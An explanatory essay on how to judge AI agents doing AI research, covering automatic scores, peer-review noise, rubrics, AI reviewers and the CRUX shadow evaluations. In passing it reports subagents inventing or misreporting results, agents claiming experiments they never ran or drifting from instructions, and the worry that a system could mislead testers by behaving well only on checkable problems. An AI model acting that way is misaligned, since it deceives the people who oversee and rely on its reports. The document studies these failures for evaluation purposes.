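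In 2025, METR had already compared what it calls algorithmic scoring, which relies on tests, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole contribution is usable. METR concludes from the March finding only that people who take algorithmic scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without human feedback or more effort to elicit their best work. An agent that received a maintainer's comments might well fix many of the rejected changes.

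The same gap appears in the speedrun, where METR estimates that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the contributions from its best agents. The speedrun has an unusually clear goal, so the gap could well be larger in research where people disagree about what counts as an improvement, but none of these studies measured that.

### Scores that hide progress

An automatic score can also make agents look worse than they are, particularly if it only records a pass or a fail. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and three successive generations of models meet three, six and nine of them. All three fail. If the next generation meets all ten, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly, even though a count of the requirements met would have shown steady progress. In *Into the Unknown*, none of the 135 papers met every condition the scientists had set, so a pass-or-fail score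 would be zero whether the typical paper missed one condition or all of them.

METR makes a related statistical argument for continuous scores. Reducing a range of grades to pass or fail discards information, so an evaluator needs more runs to detect a difference between two models. The extra runs matter when each one takes days on eight GPUs. The speedrun and PostTrainBench avoid the problem because an agent gets credit for any real improvement.

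When a task is scored on separate requirements, an experiment can earn most of the credit and still be unreliable. An agent might reproduce nine parts correctly and get a minus sign wrong in the tenth, which could reverse the conclusion. Partial scores are still useful for forecasting, because they show how quickly models are approaching the goal.

### How much of AI research do these tasks cover?

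Automatic scoring has large practical advantages. Two evaluators who run the same frozen script on the same program should get nearly the same number, whatever their views on the future of AI. Automatic scoring can also be cheap, and no expert has to spend days reading the results. A full round of PostTrainBench, with all 28 pairings of base model and benchmark, costs up to about $840 in GPU time, plus $600 to $750 to use Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent.

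The tasks may also be closer to real AI development than they first appear. Developers put a lot of work into making models cheaper to train or better on known measures, and METR notes that researchers often describe progress in AI R&D as a gain in efficiency. METR also expects some work at leading companies, including improvements to post-training, to be easy to check. If most progress comes from many small gains of this kind, scored tasks sample much of the work that matters.

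But the evaluator has done part of the research before the agent starts. For the speedrun, someone had to decide that faster training was worth pursuing, that validation loss was the right measure, and that eight runs were enough to establish a record. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in an open project, the researcher makes these decisions. An agent could be excellent at the speedrun without knowing which problem to work on next.

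METR's ideal optimisation problem has a single clear metric, steady past progress and results that are easy to verify. METR warns that each of these requirements narrows the test and could make agents look more useful than they are. It also says that many parts of AI R&D cannot easily be described as maximising an existing metric.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of those parts are among the most important. According to the paper, alignment research includes fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check, and agents could make systematic errors on them that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. The ten-failures study can't settle this worry, because it covers only failures that benchmarks could already detect.

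How much weight to give the scores depends largely on how much of an AI company's work has a usable metric, and on whether the remaining work would soon stall progress if agents took over everything that can be scored. None of these experiments measured either. An evaluator could learn something about the second by also giving the same agents open questions, but would then need people or other models that can tell a good answer from a bad one.

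## How reliably can experts, rubrics and AI reviewers judge research?

Researchers usually rely on peer review to judge work that has no answer key. At a large AI conference, three or four reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice measured how much that decision depends on who reviews the paper.

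### Two committees, one set of papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 10% of the submissions to both. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

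Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. The reviewers didn't know that a second committee was reading the same paper. The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the reviews, and the study counted these as agreements. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%.

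Some of the conflicts were over papers that area chairs had marked as ones that could as easily have gone the other way. If those count as agreements, the conflict rate in 2021 falls to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees still disagreed. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Evaluators should therefore expect more disagreement about whether an agent can do outstanding research than about whether its work is passable.

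Cortes and Lawrence traced the conflicts to the scores, which they modelled as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they corrected for strictness, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, meaning that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share it. That half can include correct judgments. If only one reviewer notices a fatal flaw, the low score still counts as subjective in this model.

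Huang reached a similar figure from public reviews at ICLR, another leading AI conference. Paper quality explained between 38% and 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. This is exploratory work by one independent researcher, and when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted less disagreement than the experiment had found.

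Hiring specialists and giving them several days would probably prevent some of the careless mistakes made by conference reviewers, who are unpaid and often rushed, but it wouldn't remove differences in taste. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Pairs of co-authors, who presumably knew their joint papers better than any reviewer, disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

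### One acceptance out of how many attempts?

Noisy decisions let a weak system succeed eventually if its developer keeps trying. Suppose each of its papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, and the developer submits 20. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The developer can then truthfully announce that its AI system has passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers is cheap and that a developer never has to disclose the failed ones, so an acceptance is weak evidence of how often the system does good research. A paper also doesn't have to be very good to have a 10% chance of acceptance. At NeurIPS 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, although some of those papers were near misses.

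The best-known case is The AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI and university researchers that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it as planned, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

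The team reported all three submissions, including the two that failed. But people had filtered the system's output at every stage, and according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), they submitted the three papers they considered best, allowing for some diversity. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions. Even if each of the three papers had only half that chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been 73%. Sakana AI's researchers concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

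Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, passed a harder test when the ACL 2025 conference accepted one of its papers for the main proceedings. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, a rate of about 20%. Intology says it submitted only this paper because it thought this one was valuable enough. Its announcement gives no count of the papers Zochi had written by then, so readers can't tell whether this one was typical or the best of many. People made the figures, checked the results and code, and replied to the reviewers. The acceptance is good evidence that Zochi can produce a publishable paper with this help, but it doesn't show how often.

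A third-party evaluator can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many papers the agent will write and reporting what happened to all of them. If reviewers can't read that many, the evaluator can give them a few chosen at random. Sakana AI had agreed with the organisers to submit only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, but three random papers would have been no more work to review than the best three.

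### What more judges can fix

The noise in a single score shrinks when several judges score the same paper and the evaluator takes the average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. Let *r* be the reliability of one judge, meaning the correlation between the scores that two independent judges give to the same set of papers. If *Q* is the variance in quality and *N* the variance in the judges' individual opinions, then *r* = *Q* / (*Q* + *N*). Averaging *k* judges leaves *Q* alone and cuts *N* to *N*/*k*, so the reliability of the average is

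r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With *r* = 0.5, which is roughly what Cortes and Lawrence's model implies, three judges give a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and nine give 4.5 / 5 = 0.90. Most of the gain comes from the first few judges.

The NeurIPS results suggest that 0.5 may be too optimistic. If it were right, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75. In 2014 they correlated at 0.55, which by the same formula means a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer. In 2021 the correlation between the committees' first scores was 0.575. Huang found that papers that year usually had four reviewers, which puts a single reviewer at about 0.25. The number of judges an evaluator needs depends heavily on which figure is right:

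| Number of judges | Reliability if *r* = 0.5 | Reliability if *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Few research questions have nine qualified judges, let alone 27. But an evaluator who wants to measure an agent's average quality, rather than the quality of a single paper, can spread the same judges over more papers so that the noise in their judgments averages out.

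The formula assumes that judges err independently. If every judge prefers polished prose, or distrusts any method that differs from their own, averaging their scores does not remove the bias. The shared bias also makes the judges look more reliable, because they agree more. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but worthless. They add that when errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, since a consistent error would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

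Discussion among judges can cause the same problem. Huang cites a study of ICLR in which reviewers' disagreement fell by 9–10% after the authors had replied. Yet at NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 between the first round and the last. These results come from different conferences, but together they suggest that discussion can make the judges on a panel agree more without bringing them closer to what another panel would conclude. An evaluator should at least record each judge's score before the discussion starts.

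To find a bias that all the judges share, the evaluator needs evidence other than their agreement. One option is to mix in papers of known quality, such as a sound paper to which a researcher has added a serious error. If all nine judges miss the error, their agreement on the other papers is weaker evidence that their judgments are correct.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

A rubric leaves judges less room to disagree, because it replaces one verdict with many small ones. A prominent example in AI research is PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. An agent must replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments.

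OpenAI's team worked with the papers' authors to turn each paper into a tree of requirements. The top level is the replication of the whole paper. This divides into the paper's main results, which divide further until each end point is a single requirement that a grader can pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 end points, an average of more than 400 per paper. Some requirements concern whether the code implements a step correctly, some whether it ran, and others whether the output matches the published finding. Each part of the tree is weighted by importance, and the weights determine how much each pass adds to the score.

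Grading hundreds of requirements by hand is slow, so OpenAI used a language model as the judge. It tested the model by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders on the same replication attempts, requirement by requirement. The judge it chose had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. F1 combines how often the judge is right when it passes a requirement with how many of the truly met requirements it passes. At 0.83, the judge still makes many mistakes on individual requirements. Over 400 requirements, these would largely cancel out if they were scattered, but not if the judge tended to pass any code that looked plausible.

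All this works because the authors have already done the research and know what the agent should find, so they can list the steps and the results that matter. No such list exists for a new question. A rubric drawn from the original personas paper would have the same flaw as any reference solution. A researcher could loosen the requirements, for instance by asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but checking each one would then require the kind of judgement that the rubric was meant to replace.

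Rubrics can still help with open questions if someone narrows the questions first, as the scientists did for Lee and colleagues. They also help catch faults that would disqualify any paper, such as a number that doesn't appear in the logs. The less an evaluator knows about what a good answer would look like, the more a rubric is limited to testing basic competence and honesty.

### AI reviewers

PaperBench's judge checks one narrow requirement at a time. An AI reviewer has the harder task of reading a whole paper and deciding whether it is good. If it could do this well, an evaluator could grade thousands of papers without depending on a few busy specialists.

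Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer to grade The AI Scientist's papers. It writes five reviews and then uses them to make a final decision. On ICLR papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, where a paper counts as good if a conference accepted it and bad if a conference rejected it. The AI reviewer was more lenient than the human reviewers. It accepted 52% of the bad papers and rejected 17% of the good ones, whereas human reviewers accepted 17% of the bad papers and rejected 52% of the good ones.

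This matters a lot if most of an agent's papers are bad. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers and ten are good. At these rates, human reviewers would accept about five of the good papers and 15 of the bad ones. The AI reviewer would accept about eight good papers and 47 bad ones. An evaluator who counted the AI reviewer's acceptances would credit the agent with about 55 good papers.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also found AI reviewers lenient. On 60 papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-based reviewers gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude-based reviewers 6.1, while people gave 4.3. Subtracting a constant from the AI scores would not correct them, because the AI reviewers also ranked the papers differently from people. Their scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores, but at 0.49 with each other.

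These two correlations show that averaging doesn't remove a bias the reviewers share. With *r* = 0.49, the average of three AI reviewers would have a respectable reliability of 0.74. But if both correlations stay the same as reviewers are added, the average's correlation with the human scores can never exceed 0.15 / √0.49 ≈ 0.21. Noise in the human scores explains part of the gap between how well the AI reviewers agree with each other and how well they agree with humans, and 60 papers are too few to estimate the 0.15 precisely. Even so, adding more reviewers of the same kind seems unlikely to close the gap.

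AI reviewers also respond to style. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. Scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average, without any new experiments. Some of the increase may be fair, since clearer writing is a merit, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the research is sound needs a score that doesn't change when only the prose does. Agents are good at producing prose, and developers could easily train them on an AI reviewer's scores, deliberately or not.

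This makes one of Lu and colleagues' own results harder to interpret. They used their AI reviewer to compare papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different language models, and papers from newer models scored higher. The newer models may well do better research, but they may also write more in the way that AI reviewers rate highly, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

The most favourable evidence for AI reviewers comes from a study that examined reviewers' criticisms instead of their scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A scientist from the relevant subfield judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was important, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. An agent running GPT-5.2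 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised a point that no human reviewer had.

The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. The researchers told them to give at most five criticisms per paper and quote evidence for each, while the human reviewers gave almost nine on average and were writing for an editor, not for this test. All 82 papers later appeared in good journals, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a bad paper.

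Like Baumann and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers resemble one another. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second human reviewer adds much more than a second AI reviewer. The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers didn't share. The AI reviewers often didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over several files, and overstated minor problems.

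That last weakness turned up on a larger scale at AAAI-26, a conference that gave every main-track paper an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in the organisers' survey found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions. But participants also said the reviews were weak at identifying which problems were important.

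AI reviewers criticize small faults but still give high scores. They may be good at finding problems but bad at judging how much each one matters, and a verdict depends on that judgment. In the CRUX experiment, for instance, AI reviews raised many of the objections that the original authors made later. An evaluator could have AI reviewers search each paper for problems and leave people to decide how serious they are.

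These studies tested older models. Lee and colleagues' judge runs on GPT-6 Astra, which is far newer than GPT-5.2, and it may be less lenient and harder to sway with style. To find out, an evaluator who relies on a new judge would have to repeat the comparison with experts, preferably on papers written by agents, because a judge that does well on human papers may still miss the mistakes agents make.

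### Replication and later influence

Peer reviewers predict whether a result will hold up and whether it will matter. With enough time and money, an evaluator can instead observe what happens. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that the empirical sciences have a fairly strong record of sorting good work from bad, and credits experiments and formal methods such as proof. The NeurIPS results don't contradict him, because even if a first reading of a paper is noisy, researchers can return to the same result for years, repeating it, building on it or dropping it.

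The easiest form of replication is to run the agent's code again. METR did this and found that some apparent records in the nanoGPT speedrun were lucky runs. Rerunning the code catches luck and false reports, but a badly designed experiment will give the same misleading result again. In a stricter test, another team writes its own code from the paper's description, which can take specialists days or weeks. Repeating the experiment with other data or a larger model is stricter still, but for some AI research the computing cost alone would rule that out.

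An evaluator who can't replicate every paper can choose a few at random to replicate after the agent has finished. If a fifth of the agent's main results don't hold up, replicating five papers has a 67% chance of exposing at least one of them. But replication can't show that a question was worth asking, so an agent could pass every time with findings that are true but trivial.

Later influence is closer to what people mean by important research. Seven years after the first NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could find in print or online, the correlation was weak (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak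 papers than strong ones.

Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Cortes and Lawrence also note that citations are a crude measure because they miss uses in industry and policy. Even so, the result should worry anyone who plans to have experts pick out an agent's most important work. Reviewers did slightly better when the review form asked them directly about impact (0.16), and the best predictor was their confidence in their own reviews (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

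The main drawback of this standard is the wait. After seven years, nobody would still be using the AI system that wrote the papers, and a company deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards can't wait even one year. Influence can show sooner inside a company, for example when another team adopts an agent's method for its next model, but an outsider would need the company's records to see it.

### Judging how the agent produced the work

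All of these methods mainly evaluate the finished research. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader deciding whether to trust a string theory textbook could try to follow its claims, or could look at who wrote it and how other physicists checked it. Most people do some of both, and rely more on the process when they can't judge the output themselves.

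The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. If the suspect could invent one easily, the same details would prove much less.

Reviewers of human papers rely on this kind of background knowledge, often without noticing. A long paper with many consistent tables suggests months of real work, since faking it would take a lot of effort and risk a career. An agent can write the same tables in minutes without running any experiments, and in Lee and colleagues' benchmark many agents claimed work they had not done. Reviewers who trust an agent's paper as much as a colleague's will therefore be too generous.

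An evaluator can replace some of the missing evidence by examining the research process. The logs show whether the agent ran the experiments it reported and how many others it left out. The evaluator can also give the agent research tasks that do have answers and check whether its reports are accurate. Carlsmith describes a version of this for training, in which people train an AI system on the easiest problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems too hard for them to check. He warns that this fails if the system is deliberately misleading its testers, because it could behave well only on the problems they can check.

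Process evidence, such as logs and discarded drafts, can rule out many of the flaws that make a convincing paper worthless. Conference reviewers can rarely check for these flaws because they see little beyond the paper, but an evaluator who runs the agent can keep every log and draft and show them to the judges. This evidence doesn't settle what counts as good research, though. Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so a claim that an agent works at the level of top experts depends on who chose the experts.

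## What happened when agents were given unanswered research questions?

The personas experiment is one of two that Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations, because the agent investigates the same question as an unpublished paper without seeing that work. The researchers who wrote the paper then grade the agent's result.

An unpublished question guards against contamination, which occurs when an agent can get the answers to a test from its training data or the web. Neither source can contain the findings while they are private, but this protection ends when they are published. The personas paper is now public, so next year's model could have been trained on its findings or could look them up, and a good answer from that model would prove much less.

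The essay *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduced CRUX, a project for evaluating AI on long, messy tasks. In CRUX's previous test, a similar agent had built and shipped an iPhone app by itself, so the team already knew such an agent could finish a long engineering project.

### Two questions and six days

One question was the personas question, and the other, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his coauthors, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models read some labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the examples, accuracy can fall unnoticed, because the correct labels that would reveal it arrive late or never. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has dropped but ignores harmless changes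 in the data. The method also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from any company. It had $3,000 to spend on calls to Anthropic's models, separate credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and access to the open web. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment and hand work to subagents, which are other copies of the model with their own instructions. In pilot runs, agents had rushed into writing, so the team told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

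The team intervened three times, but never helped with the research itself. First, a bug in OpenClaw kept crashing the agents' sessions, so the team added a patch that restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files. Sessions restarted 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Second, the team gave both agents a sixth day because, when the original five ended, they had submitted papers that their own reviewer rated a weak reject, along with plans for further work. Third, the team asked for a clearer rewrite because the writing was so hard to follow.

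The authors then graded the papers on the form that NeurIPS reviewers use.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

For the personas question, the agent trained models to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and treated each change in the weights as a direction in trait space. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, saw no principle behind the choice of these five traits, and the results did not hold up when the agent used ten. He also distrusted the main measure, the share of words in a model's output that came from a list for each trait. The agent had trained the models on text typical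 of each trait, so they might use more of the listed words without changing much otherwise.

The detector agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat general-purpose methods, and concluded that no useful signal exists. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work, but a few failures can't rule out every other signal. The agent instead offered a general-purpose detector, which Nguyen considered either identical to one earlier method or a fraction of another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data.

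Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and by the hundreds of GPU hours the agents had managed without trouble. Africa thought one result significant, at least because it went against expectations: a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without taking misaligned actions. The agents debugged their own GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and compiled finished documents. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't get past.

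### How the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five failures: poor judgment about what makes a paper publishable, lack of creativity in fixing a flawed design, failure to backtrack from dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions.

Several of these show up in the first day. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. It tested one, saw some positive results, and dropped the other two after five hours. It had also hoped to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but gave up after one early test found no effect. The detector agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent its remaining days on a paper arguing that the job couldn't be done.

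Many of these early tests were underpowered, meaning too small to detect an effect reliably. A null result from such a test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and rejected each idea too quickly, so they ended up with the dullest one. They could have started again at any time by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

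The personas agent also used just over a third of its API budget, and the detector agent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge time because they learn from human writing. An agent can reread and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to plan around that speed.

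Both agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. In a run of several days, a scaffold has to summarize older parts of the record to fit the model's memory, and Kirgis and colleagues think instructions were lost in those summaries.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. If the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the software set the agent to work again. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had little left for a full-scale experiment or for writing. It did use a real dataset that had shifted over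 time or place, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The paper still had no new contribution, and some of its figures had formatting errors. Kirgis and colleagues give it no score out of 6, so they base their claim that the result was similar on the failures they saw.

Beforehand, the twelve forecasters' estimates of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept ranged from 10% or less to 95%.

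| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least a weak accept | Median 30% | Neither paper |
| A novel, defensible answer, or one that impresses the reviewer | Median 60% | Minor findings interested the authors |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | No |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 | No sign in the logs |
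| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes |

The forecasters therefore underestimated the agents' engineering, and most also underestimated the agents' honesty. The agents began with more marketable claims but withdrew them when the experiments failed. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught the problem each time.

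### Why didn't the AI reviewers save the papers?

Each agent could get criticism from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. In its last review of the personas paper, it called the traits "hand-picked" and asked whether the word lists measured verbosity or only a change of topic. In its last review of the detector paper, it noted that the failure of six signals doesn't establish that no signal could work. Africa and Nguyen later made much the same points.

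But the AI reviews listed these fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. That can lead to a bad paper, because admitting that the traits were hand-picked takes one sentence, while replacing them takes days of new experiments. The agents had time to run the experiments but mostly just admitted the problem. They narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could call the paper honest, and Africa noticed the hypotheses getting less interesting each time.

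The reviews were also too gentle. They mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright, which may have led the agents to think that a little more polishing would be enough. When the reviewing tools gave different verdicts, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that AI reviewers are better at recognising good research than agents are at producing it. If so, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as a training reward, and agents might improve quickly. But they also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have judged both correctly. Fifteen rejections of the same two papers don't show how the reviewer would treat a good paper.

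One test would be to show the same reviewer the team's own papers on the same two questions, with the names removed. If it rejected those as firmly as the agents' papers, its verdicts would not be measuring quality, even if its individual criticisms were sound. The team would have to run this test on its own machines or wait for publication, since sending an unpublished paper to an outside website could leak the findings.

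### Were the authors fair judges?

The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. There is some sign that this affected their judgments. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this comment out of a real review. The agent had never seen Africa's paper, and a different point might have been just as good.

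Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. The scores support them, since bias would have to have lowered the personas paper's score by two points and the detector paper's by three to keep them from a borderline accept. The main objections also don't depend on preferring another method. For example, concluding from a few failures that nothing can work is a mistake in any approach. The AI reviewers, which had no paper of their own to defend, raised the same problems.

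The team released the reviews and logs so that other experts can judge for themselves. For now, those experts can fully assess only the personas question, because the original detector paper is still private and the team has withheld the agent's version and its detailed logs.

The graders were also not independent of the study. Africa and Nguyen are coauthors of it, Africa was one of the forecasters, and another author of the detector paper, Stephan Rabanser, is on CRUX's core team. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these roles and invite researchers who disagree with them to collaborate on later rounds. Grades from an outside specialist who read the agent's paper and the human paper without knowing which was which would be more convincing still, and would also supply a human baseline. The original papers were submissions to NeurIPS, and peer review is so noisy that nobody can assume a demanding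 rival would have accepted them.

Other objections are that the agents did not have a fair chance. The original authors spent far longer on their papers and used many more GPU hours. Kirgis and colleagues answer that they gave the agents only one question from each paper, that the original authors considered the budget sufficient, and that the agents left much of it unspent. This is a good defence of the budget but a weaker one of the format, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. That may have pushed the detector agent towards its overblown negative claim.

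The team also couldn't test the strongest model available, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. CRUX would need special access to find out what the full model can do. Two questions are also very few, especially as both called for a good deal of creativity. Kirgis and colleagues say their findings might not carry over to more incremental research, which could be a large part of what AI companies do.

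### Fifteen problems with the bar set in advance

In a shadow evaluation, the author decides what counts as good enough after reading the agent's paper. For their October 2026 benchmark, Lee and colleagues had the ten scientists decide this beforehand. Claude Opus 5 expanded each scientist's short proposal into a full task description and two rubrics, one for the science and the required files and one for honesty. The scientists then reviewed the text line by line and made 112 edits.

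One problem shows how this turned a scientist's standard into something a judge could check. The agent had to find a way to choose measurements so that a function could be reconstructed from fewer of them than two existing methods needed. An early version of the task asked for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version required it on at least four of the five. On each of those, the new method had to match the accuracy that the existing methods reached with their full budget, using no more than half as many measurements.

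To pass, a paper had to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions. The agents knew all the conditions in advance, so none failed by guessing wrong about what the scientist wanted. They started with the original paper, its code and its data, and had internet access and no time limit. Six of the problems came with eight high-end GPUs. If an agent stopped but judged its own work incomplete, the researchers relaunched it, for up to five rounds.

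No paper passed, but the agents differed a lot in how close they came.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the honesty check (of 15) | Science and file requirements met | Papers that met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
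| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44% | 0 |

The zero at the top level is partly due to a strict rule: a paper fails if it misses a single requirement. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of requirements, independently of one another, a perfect paper would pass a list of 50 only 36% of the time. Some requirements were also closer to record-keeping than to science, and 128 of the 135 submissions lacked files such as a dated plan written before the experiments. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, and no agent met 90% of the success conditions on more than four problems, so most of the papers would still have fallen well short under a gentler rule.

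Lee and colleagues checked their AI judge against the scientists, who read three anonymous agent papers for each original paper. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. On broader questions of scientific quality and impact, it agreed with about two-thirds of the criticisms that the rubrics covered. In one disagreement, the judge praised a paper for comparing its method with earlier ones, but the scientist objected that it only summarised earlier work and never explained how that work had led to the new method.

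This check has the same gap as the CRUX reviews. It shows that the judge can find faults in papers that failed, but not that it would recognise a success. The ranking has a further problem, because the judge runs on GPT-6 Astra, which is also the top-scoring model. The papers in the check came from Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody compared the judge with experts on papers written by its own model.

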